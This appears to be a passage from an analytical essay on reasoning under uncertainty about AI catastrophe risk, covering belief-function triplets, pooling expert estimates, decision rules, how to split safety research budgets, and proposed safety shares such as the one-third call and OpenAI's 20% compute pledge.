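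- The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could also have stars.
- A reasonable probability is 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides you have seen.

Lohn writes such a state of evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the evidence for the outcome, N is the evidence against it and I is the remaining ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N.

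The theory works best when the evidence is about a source's reliability rather than the question itself. Suppose Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives you a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The other 20% isn't evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right man. Belief is closer to the chance that the evidence proves his guilt than to the chance that he is guilty.

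To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives 1/3, which assumes that the unseen sides have as many stars as the seen ones. Someone could also split the ignorance evenly between the outcome happening and not happening, so that p = C + I/2. The two methods can give very different answers:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split evenly |
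|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | about 0.50 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.50 |

Lohn uses the top two triplets to show that "25%" can mean different things. An expert with the first thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that most of it points to safety, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing. The distinction is useful, but his formula handles the second expert badly. It bases her probability entirely on 0.4% of the evidence she would need, and if C rose from 0.001 to 0.003, her probability would jump from 25% to 50%. With total ignorance, the formula divides zero by zero. A footnote in the brief compares ignorance to a starting probability of 0.5, but someone who starts there and learns almost nothing should stay near 0.5 rather than drop to 0.25. An even split avoids these problems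 but relies on the principle of indifference.

The choice of formula affects one of Lohn's examples. He shows that the sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 forecasting project could have had the same Belief in catastrophe although their probabilities differed by a factor of 250. The sceptics might have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.1%, and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 25%. If we split the ignorance evenly, the same triplets give 25% and 50%, so the factor falls to about 2. Lohn says only that such triplets are mathematically possible, and nobody asked the participants how much they thought they didn't know.

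Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. The answers would be more useful than a single figure such as 25%, but they could also mislead. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policies, and an official who hears that catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" will probably be alarmed. But the triplet behind that figure, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], also makes the absence of a catastrophe 99.9% plausible.

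### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% confident. To combine their estimates, an analyst must first decide how to treat the remaining 85% and 80%.

If she treats the rest as ignorance, the combined evidence points to catastrophe if either expert's evidence does, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. This is higher than either expert's figure because each has some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it.

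If she treats the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule throws out the conflict and rescales what is left, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

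Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles and interpreted them differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their figures, takes the square root and rescales. This gives about 0.17 when neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance. Logarithmic pooling is probably the best of these methods for AI risk, because experts in that field mostly read one another's work.

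| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The same two statements can therefore yield a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls the methods' capacity to give such strange and varied results "an important shortcoming" and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh on the paradoxes. In a well-known example of Zadeh's, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that he has concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything the doctors disagree about, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour.

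Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the theory, objects to treating Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper limits on a probability. They work as limits for the die, but may not after someone has combined conflicting sources. For the two experts, Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.042, well below what either of them said. But Pearl thinks the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", and that seems the right use for it. An expert can report what she knows and doesn't know as a triplet, and someone who has to choose can then look for a separate rule for making the choice.

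### Choosing with a range

The programme of safety tests costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, so its decision threshold is 1%. The planner accepts any probability from the sceptics' 0.1% to the concerned group's 25%.

| | Expected cost at 0.1% | Expected cost at 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the measure | 1.9 | 226 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 250 | 24 |

Under the worst-case rule, she picks the option whose worst expected cost is lowest. That is the measure, at 226 against 250.

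Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available at the same probability. If she buys the measure and the right figure was 0.1%, she has spent 0.9 more than she needed to. If she does nothing and the right figure was 25%, she has lost 24 that she could have saved. Her largest possible regret is smaller if she buys the measure, so she buys it.

Maximality does not decide between the two options, because neither is better throughout the range. Doing nothing is cheaper if the probability is 0.1%, and the measure is cheaper if it is 25%.

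The worst-case and regret rules agree here because the measure costs so little. If it cost 20, a planner using the worst-case rule would still buy it, since her highest expected cost would be 245 with it and 250 without it. Under minimax regret she would not, since her largest regret would be 19.9 from buying it and 5 from doing nothing. In a choice like this one, a planner using the worst-case rule chooses as if the probability were 25%, the top of the range, and a planner using minimax regret chooses as if it were 12.55%, the midpoint, though neither has to believe the figure. Elga's complaint about the midpoint therefore applies here too, because each rule brings an exact figure back into the decision.

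The ends of the range matter a great deal. If the planner lowered the top from 25% to 1.5%, the midpoint would fall to 0.8%, and under minimax regret she would reject even the original measure, which costs 1. If she had no idea of the probability and used a range of 0% to 100%, under the worst-case rule she would act as if catastrophe were certain.

Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody would choose can also change the decision. Say the measure costs 10. The largest regrets are 9.9 for buying it and 15 for doing nothing, so the planner buys it. Suppose she could also scrap an existing safeguard, which would save 12 if the probability is 0.1% but lose 50 if it is 25%. She won't scrap it, but the possible saving of 12 raises the largest regret for buying the measure to 21.9. The largest regret for doing nothing stays at 15, so under the rule she should now do nothing.

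### Robust decision making

The policy researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed another approach at RAND. Planners usually try to agree on a forecast and then look for the best action. In robust decision making, they start with possible actions and look for conditions under which each would fail. A robust strategy is one that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The method has five steps:

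1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the facts they are unsure of and the results they care about, and build a model that connects them.
2. They run each strategy through the model many times, with different combinations of the uncertain facts.
3. They search the results, usually by computer, for what the failures have in common.
4. They change the strategy to deal with those failures, and run it again.
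5. They compare the remaining strategies and ask how likely the bad futures would have to be before they preferred a different one.

Here is a tiny version. The planner is unsure how likely a catastrophe is and how much of the loss safety tests would remove. She tries three values for each, with the same loss of 1,000 and a cost of 1. The table gives the expected gain from testing compared with doing nothing:

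| Probability of catastrophe | Tests remove nothing | Tests remove 10% | Tests remove 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| 2% | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 25% | −1 | +24 | +49 |

Testing loses money in the five of nine futures where the tests don't work or the risk is only 0.1%. To limit the loss if the tests don't work, the planner designs a pilot study that costs 0.1 and shows whether they do. If they don't, she stops and loses 0.1 instead of 1. If they do, she goes ahead and is 0.1 worse off than without the pilot. She still loses about 1 when the tests work but the risk is 0.1%, because the pilot doesn't measure the risk.

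This exercise improved the plan without anyone agreeing on a probability. A group that included both sceptics and concerned experts could have done it, and would probably have agreed on the pilot more easily than on a figure for the risk.

But the planner still had to choose the rows and columns, so failure in five futures out of nine doesn't mean a 56% chance of failure. If she had added rows for 0.2% and 0.3%, testing would have failed in 11 futures out of 15, although nothing about the world would have changed. She also left out futures in which the tests raise the risk, for instance by giving companies false confidence, so her model can't show that danger.

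People who use these methods therefore still have to judge what is likely. A planner who sets the top of her range at 25%, or leaves out the futures in which tests backfire, has decided that the possibilities she excludes are too unlikely or too poorly supported to matter. That judgement can decide the outcome, and readers may overlook it because it doesn't look like a forecast. But it is often easier than choosing a single probability, because people can agree that the risk is above the 1% threshold without agreeing on a figure.

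## How probabilities translate into shares of research effort

People who agree that the risk from AI is above 1% may agree to pay for safety work and still have no idea how to divide the money. Suppose a planner has $100 million for three lines of research:

- alignment, which means giving AI systems the aims their makers intend
- monitoring, which means catching systems that misbehave
- misuse, which means stopping people from using AI in attacks

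A funder might think that exactly one of three research areas will decide whether a catastrophe happens, with a 50% chance that it is alignment, 30% that it is monitoring and 20% that it is misuse. The catastrophe would be equally bad in each case. An effort share is the fraction of a budget, staff or computing supply that goes to one line of work. The probabilities don't by themselves justify effort shares of 50/30/20, because the shares should also depend on how much each extra dollar achieves in each area.

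### From probabilities to shares

If every dollar achieves as much as the one before, she should spend all the money on alignment, because a dollar spent there has a 50% chance of going to the line that matters, against 30% for monitoring and 20% for misuse. Splitting the money 50/30/20 would give the line that matters $38 million on average (0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20), compared with $50 million if alignment gets everything.

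She has a reason to spread the money only if there are diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar on a line adds less than the one before. One common assumption is that the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. If a line has weight w (the chance that it is the one that matters) and already has x dollars, the next dollar is worth w/x. She should keep moving money to wherever the next dollar does the most good, until it does equally well everywhere. With amounts in millions, that happens at 50/30/20:

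0.5/50 = 0.3/30 = 0.2/20 = 0.01

So the shares equal the probabilities if returns are logarithmic, and in general only then.

Returns may also follow a power of spending, xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, four times the money buys twice the benefit. The next dollar is worth a × w × xᵃ⁻¹, and making this equal across the lines gives

share proportional to w^(1/(1 − a))

For a = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so she squares the weights to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38. For a = 0.8 the exponent is 5, and small differences between the weights produce much larger differences between the shares.

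| Benefit of spending x | Alignment | Monitoring | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns, x | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| x^0.8 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Square root, x^0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Logarithm of x | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Approaches a ceiling, −1/x | 42% | 32% | 26% |

(Rounding makes the square-root row add up to 101%.) The same three probabilities support giving alignment everything and giving it less than half.

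The weights also have to reflect how much extra spending would achieve in each line of research. If doubling the spending on alignment achieved only half as much as doubling it on the other lines, alignment's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. With logarithmic returns, the best split would then be 33/40/27, and monitoring would get the most money even though alignment is more likely to matter.

### Why research might have logarithmic returns

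The planner can't look up the returns to AI safety research, but there are some general reasons to expect them to be roughly logarithmic. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that a field made up of many different one-off problems will have such returns over a wide range of spending.

He assumes that some problems are thousands of times harder than others, that there are about the same number at each level of difficulty, and that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. If ten problems cost about $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, researchers who start with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each group brings roughly the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before, so the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm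 of total spending.

Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two other cases: one where they know everything and start with the problems that offer the most benefit per dollar, and one where they know nothing and work on all the problems at once. Returns are roughly logarithmic in both cases, though they fall a little more slowly in the second. In his example of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the next dollar is worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units of effort as after 200. If returns were exactly logarithmic, it would be worth a fifth as much. He excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because progress there comes in a single jump. Some people hope for such a discovery in alignment.

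Evidence from other fields suggests that research has logarithmic returns. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, as they would with logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt notes the same pattern in new drugs approved in the United States, though he accepts that approvals may also have slowed for other reasons. For medical research, he estimates that if spending grows 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. AI safety researchers have no agreed measure of progress that would allow this calculation.

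Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the leading contributors to scientific fields and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. Cotton-Barratt says this count is only a rough measure of progress. But if the finding applies to AI safety research, most of which is new, the planner should lean towards 66/24/11 rather than 50/30/20.

### How exact a share has to be

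She may be able to tolerate that uncertainty, because a moderately wrong split wastes surprisingly little. With logarithmic returns, if the best shares are w and she uses shares q instead, her loss is

Σ w ln(w/q)

where Σ means adding up the three lines and ln is the natural logarithm. For equal thirds this is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.333) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.333) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.333) = 0.069

A loss of L does as much damage as cutting the budget by a fraction 1 − e⁻ᴸ, which is about 7% here, so splitting $100 million into equal thirds does as much good as the best split of $93 million. A 40/35/25 split would waste only 2%. Halving a small error cuts the waste to roughly a quarter, so a 45/32.5/22.5 split, which is half as far from the best one, would waste about 0.5%.

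(The same formula gives the extra penalty that a forecaster should expect under the logarithmic scoring rule if she believes the probabilities w but announces q.)

But with an extreme split such as 90/5/5, she would waste 41% of the budget, because monitoring and misuse would each get a small fraction of what they should. These results depend on the returns, as the table shows.

| Split | Logarithmic | Square root | x^0.8 | Constant |
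|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 7% | 12% | 22% | 33% |
| 40/35/25 | 2% | 7% | 18% | 29% |
| 50/30/20 | 0% | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| 66/24/11 | 6% | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| 90/5/5 | 41% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 100/0/0 | 100% | 34% | 2% | 0% |

The 100% in the bottom row is an artefact of the formula, which treats a line of research with no funding as an infinite loss because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Cotton-Barratt himself expects the law to fail at the very start of a field.

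Rough, balanced shares therefore waste little money if returns diminish fairly quickly, but an equal split wastes up to a third of it if returns hardly diminish at all. For a planner who has no idea which column applies, 66/24/11 is a reasonable choice because it never wastes more than 16% in this table.

She might also have swapped the weights for alignment and misuse. If the right weights are 20/30/50, her 50/30/20 split wastes 24% of the budget with logarithmic returns. Equal thirds would waste 7% whether or not she has swapped them. Someone whose weights are little better than guesses may reasonably prefer equal thirds, which in this example would cost $7 million if the weights are right and save about $17 million if they are swapped.

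The table also limits what she should pay to find out more. With a budget of $100 million, switching from equal thirds to the best split is worth $7 million, so a $1 million study that would reveal the right weights is probably a good buy. The same study would make no sense with a budget of $1 million, because it would use up all the money.

### The flat maximum

Decision analysts call this pattern a flat maximum. Small departures from the best choice hardly change the result, just as a few steps from the top of a smooth hill hardly change your height. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, wrote that people had rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". Experimenters were dismayed because they were paying volunteers to answer carefully and found that careless answers barely reduced the volunteers' pay.

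In one example, a volunteer has to say which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. She should name the first object whenever she is more than 50% confident that it is brighter. If her confidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and she names the second object unless she is at least 75% confident in the first, she loses only about 8% of her expected earnings.

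But a volunteer who flipped a coin without looking at the objects would still earn two thirds as much as a perfect one, so an 8% loss is a quarter of the most a volunteer could gain by looking. Because a percentage of the total can make an error look smaller than it is, a planner should compare her loss with the most that planning could have gained. With logarithmic returns, moving from equal thirds to the best split gains only 7%, which is the entire benefit of having weights.

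The psychologist Robyn Dawes found something similar in prediction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with simple formulas. In one, psychology students tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by other students. The table gives correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation:

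| Predicting | Average judge | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat the fitted weights except in the study of patients, which had far more data. Dawes explains that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases for each measure before they do better than equal weights, and the study of 90 students had nine for each measure. Even random weights did about as well as formulas based on the judges' own behaviour, as long as each weight had the right sign.

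Robyn Dawes concluded from work with Bernard Corrigan that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then to add them up. Denver used this approach in the 1970s, when the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers couldn't agree on how much weight to give to stopping an attacker, to injury and to the danger for bystanders, so two researchers suggested weighting them equally. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets, and the ratings led to one that stopped attackers better than the old bullet and was less likely to injure people. The city council accepted it. Only eight bullets were in contention, because for each of the rest there was another bullet at least as good in every respect, so good alternatives may have mattered more here than the weights.

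*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 models that use past returns to calculate the best portfolio. None of the models was consistently better across seven datasets. Equal division ignores useful information, but that did less harm than the errors the models made by fitting chance movements in the data. For a portfolio of 25 assets, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division.

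Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no model won in every case. But the models significantly beat equal division on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, in 19 cases, compared with five in the original study. The more volatile markets of recent years probably helped them.

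More data also helped. On a set of American industry portfolios, the classic model did much worse than equal division when it used only the last ten years of returns. It did much better when it used all the earlier years too.

Research budgets differ from both Dawes's formulas and investment portfolios. Stock prices already reflect what other investors think, so no stock is an obvious bargain, while one line of research can easily be ten times as useful per dollar as another. But the danger of optimising with bad inputs applies to research budgets too. A planner of AI research has no history of returns at all, so if she calculates a share of effort to the nearest percentage point, most of the detail comes from her guesses.

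The danger of relying on an overestimate is greatest when a funder concentrates her money. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) argues that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average. Suppose three projects are each worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, independently of the others. The highest estimate is 15 unless all three are too low, so it averages 13.75, but the chosen project is worth only 10. If a funder puts 92% of her budget into the line of research with the highest weight, that weight is probably too high.

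Equal division, like the principle of indifference, gives results that depend on how the list is divided. If the planner counts misuse as two lines, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and divides the money into quarters, misuse gets 50%. With her original weights and logarithmic returns, this wastes 20% of the budget. Anyone who proposes equal shares should explain why the lines are comparable in size.

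### The whole field and one funder

All these splits describe the total effort on each line of research. Proposals that AI companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety also concern a total. Most funders control only a small part of the total effort, so they have to consider what everybody else is doing.

Suppose 1,000 researchers already work on the three lines: 700 on alignment, 200 on monitoring and 100 on misuse. A funder can pay for 100 more. She has the same weights and assumes logarithmic returns, so she would like to split the 1,100 people 550/330/220. Alignment already has more than 550, and she can't move anyone out of it. She should therefore hire nobody for alignment and divide the other 400 people between monitoring and misuse in a ratio of 3 to 2. That means 240 for monitoring and 160 for misuse, so she adds 40 to monitoring and 60 to misuse.

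Her own split is then 0/40/60, although she thinks alignment is the line most likely to matter. She would have reason to hire alignment researchers only after the other two lines had gained a total of 400 people. A journalist who saw her grants might wrongly conclude that she thinks alignment is unimportant.

If she copied her weights into her own budget, she would lose about a quarter of the possible gain:

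| Where the next 100 people go | Benefit compared with the best choice |
|---|---|
| 0/40/60 | 100% |
| All to misuse | 93% |
| Equal thirds | 85% |
| 50/30/20 | 76% |
| All to alignment | 45% |

An extreme split can be nearly the best choice for a small funder. If she assigns all her researchers to misuse, she gets 93% of the possible benefit and has only one line of research to understand and manage. The same split would be terrible for the field as a whole. If every funder reasoned this way without talking to the others, they could together assign too many researchers to misuse.

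She also has to decide who already counts as working on a line of research. Many people in companies and universities try to make AI systems more reliable for ordinary commercial reasons, and researchers disagree about how much this helps to prevent a catastrophe. If half of the 700 alignment researchers were doing work that didn't help prevent one, the effective numbers would be 350/200/100, and her next 100 people should go 25/25/50. A change in how she counts can therefore affect her split as much as a large change in her probabilities.

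### Where the formulas break down

Smooth curves leave out the minimum funding a line of research may need. A team may need expensive computers and several kinds of specialist before it produces anything. Suppose returns follow a square root, but a line achieves nothing with less than $25 million. The formula gives a split of about $66 million, $24 million and $11 million, so both monitoring and misuse fall short and the money for them is wasted. The best split is now 50/25/25. The 66/24/11 split would need more than twice the budget to do as much good, if monitoring and misuse still achieved nothing. Near a threshold, a small error in the split can therefore greatly reduce the good done, despite the flat maximum of the smooth curve.

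The formulas also assume that exactly one line matters and that the lines don't affect one another. Suppose instead that the planner has $100 million to spend on two safety methods. Each has a 50% chance of working if it gets all the money and a 25% chance if it gets half, and they succeed or fail independently. If one working method is enough to prevent a catastrophe, spending everything on one gives a 50% chance of safety, and splitting the money gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or 44%. If both methods have to work, spending everything on one gives no chance, while splitting gives 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. So the planner has to know whether one success is enough or more are needed before she can use any probabilities. Any one of the four ways to survive that Cappelen and colleagues described would be enough.

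Safety work can also speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In most of the cases Gan tested, the company loses little by fixing these shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. The exception is safety research that also advances capability. More of it may bring dangerous systems sooner, so it becomes important to find out how large this effect is before fixing the shares. Gan's figures come from a scenario based on judgments about risk, so they illustrate how the parts of the problem interact but can't be used to set a company's actual shares.

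Some work may do more harm than good. For example, a team that studies misuse might publish a method that attackers copy. Suppose the planner gives misuse a weight of 0.2, but the true weight is −0.1. With square-root returns, splitting the budget into equal thirds would waste about 52% of it, compared with 12% in the earlier table. Keeping harmful work off the list is therefore more important than choosing the right shares for the rest. Dawes's random weights also worked only because he had given each one the right sign.

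Finally, researchers are better suited to some areas than others, and they can't switch areas as quickly as funders can move money. A mathematician can't quickly become a biologist, for example. If the field were already at 50/30/20 with logarithmic returns, an extra person of average ability would be equally useful in every area, so each newcomer should do what she is best at. In the field of 700/200/100, an extra person of average ability is 2.8 times as useful on misuse as on alignment (0.2/100 divided by 0.5/700). A researcher who would be four times as productive in alignment as in misuse should still choose alignment, because her advantage there is greater than 2.8.

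## Shares of effort that have been proposed, and how they were defended

The two best-known figures for AI safety's share of effort, a third and a fifth, both appeared without a calculation. They may still be reasonable, because people use such figures for different purposes. Suppose someone says "a third of the research budget for safety":

| The third is | The speaker claims that | To defend it, the speaker needs |
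|---|---|---|
| a floor | anything less is too little | evidence that more safety work is worth its cost at every share below a third |
| a target | a third is about the best share | a comparison with larger shares as well as smaller ones |
| a bargaining position | asking for a third will get a better result than asking for something else | a forecast of how the other side will react |
| a description | a third goes to safety now | a count, with a definition of safety work and of the total |

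A minimum share is easier to defend than a target, because people can see that 1% is too low without knowing the best share. But a government that makes the minimum compulsory must also be able to check that companies meet it.

### One third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

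Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for spending more on safety. Companies can make AI more capable by training bigger models, but solving the safety problems takes deliberate work. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and the possible harms include human extinction. These are good reasons to think that safety gets too little, but they would support 10% or 50% of the budget about as well as a third. Bengio and colleagues also describe a third as "comparable" to what the same organisations spend on capabilities. If capabilities got the other two thirds, they would get twice as much as safety, so the comparison is either loose or assumes that a good part of the budget goes to neither.

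Bengio and colleagues say "at least" one-third, so the figure is a minimum. They admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, but they don't say how unsure they are about the one-third figure or why the minimum shouldn't be a quarter.

The definition of safety work is also broad. It includes reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, and building defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and influence campaigns. If a company spent 3% of its research budget on preventing loss of control and 20% on making its chatbot reliable and unbiased, it could report 23%, which is most of the proposed third, without doing any additional work. We also can't compare the third directly with the 1–3%, because the third is a share of money and the 1–3% is a share of papers, and some papers cost a thousand times more than others.

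### A fifth of the computing power

The day after *Science* published the call, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had broken a promise of this kind. The company had made it in July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), when it set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power.)

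OpenAI said the work needed a lot of computing power because it planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a huge scale. But the company gave no reason for choosing 20% over 10% or 40%.

It also left the meaning of 20% unclear. Suppose the machines OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year, and that its capacity then doubled every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. The promise could mean any of these:

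| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company has | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 machines, for all four years | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's output from those machines, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

The wording "secured to date" rules out the first reading, though it's probably how many people understood the promise.

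The team was apparently no better informed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. One said the company never told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. All of them said the team never got anything close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers set the team's allocation every quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned, and didn't respond to *Fortune*'s questions.

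Tech Brew later cited a *New Yorker* report that the team had received only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". So the team very likely got far less than it needed for its plans.

It's harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise. If the company meant to provide 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth, it was on schedule when it closed the team. The announcement also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to that team, and expected several teams to contribute, so OpenAI could have claimed that others were using it. A promised share is useful to outsiders only if they know what it is a share of, know when it is due, and can check whether it was provided.

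### What one company spends now

Anthropic reported that it used 6% of its research and development computing for safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The figure was 12% for research driven by AI systems.

Figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* allow a rough estimate of the amounts involved. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that paid for training, research and internal use. If 6% of the $5.93 billion went to safety throughout, safety got about $360 million, or 4% of Anthropic's total computing spending. A third of the $5.93 billion would have been almost $2 billion.

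People can therefore quote 12% to praise Anthropic or 4% to criticise it. One week may also be unusual, and the company itself decides what counts as safety research. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic's draft prospectus doesn't disclose how much the company has spent on safety.

Computing power is also only part of the research effort. A mathematician who works on alignment with pen and paper adds nothing to the 6%, and a single large training run can use more computing power than hundreds of small experiments. If safety research needs less computing power per person than other research, its share of staff will be higher than its share of computing power.

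Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether 6% is too low.

### Shares that a law could enforce

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tentatively suggests that the US government could require leading AI companies to use minimum shares of their computing power for two purposes. For example, they might have to use at least 70% to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable.

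A company might label ordinary research as safety research to evade the second floor. The group therefore wants companies to publish the code and results of all work counted toward it, apart from agreed exceptions. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, if companies have to publish too much, researchers may avoid testing their company's best methods in order to keep them secret.

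The group proposed starting the safety floor at around 5%, so that little harm would follow even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities. Auditors would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and the floor would then rise to something like 25%. This is a better defence than either the third or the fifth received, because it explains why the first number is small and what evidence would justify a larger one. The 25% is still only an example. When the group modelled its effects, it assumed that safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power spent on them directly, which would double the effective capability share.

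The group would ideally limit risk directly, for instance to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. But auditors can check how computing power is used much more easily than they can check such a probability. Requiring a minimum share of effort is cruder, but it can work even when the people enforcing it disagree about the danger.

Gan actually calculates a share. His starting point assumes that a company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. A regulator then allows customers to lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the dangerous period. In the model, the value of those services grows with the square root of the customers' share, so their share can fall to

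45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%

If capability research keeps its 50%, safety gets the remaining 14.8%.

The share in this calculation depends on how much customers have to give up, not on the probability of catastrophe. Gan assumes a 75% probability at full speed, which a 14.8% share for safety lowers to 58%, but customers could fund the same share if the probability at full speed were 25%. If the regulator let them lose 34.5% of their services, safety would get about 31%, close to the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. The 11.5% loss is a policy setting that Gan chose, so the calculation still relies on somebody's judgement of how much sacrifice is acceptable.

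A constant share isn't the best plan in his model. With the same sacrifice, the most detailed plan he tested that doesn't change capability research lowers the risk to 51%. It starts with more than a third of all computing in safety and cuts that to 5% by the halfway point. Starting high helps because early knowledge protects against all the later danger, and because customers lose less early on, when computing power is scarcer and the models are worse.

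The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the process is more valuable, partly because smarter AI systems could help with safety research. Gan's main case leaves out this help. He finds that the best plan could shift towards later spending only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. That might well happen if AI systems take over much of the research, and people who disagree about whether it will happen should also disagree about the shares.

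A government could also wait to encourage a shift in effort until the danger reaches a set level. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes such thresholds for automated AI research. If companies passed one, the government would encourage them to move computing power and talent to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Anyone proposing this has to justify both the threshold and the amount moved.

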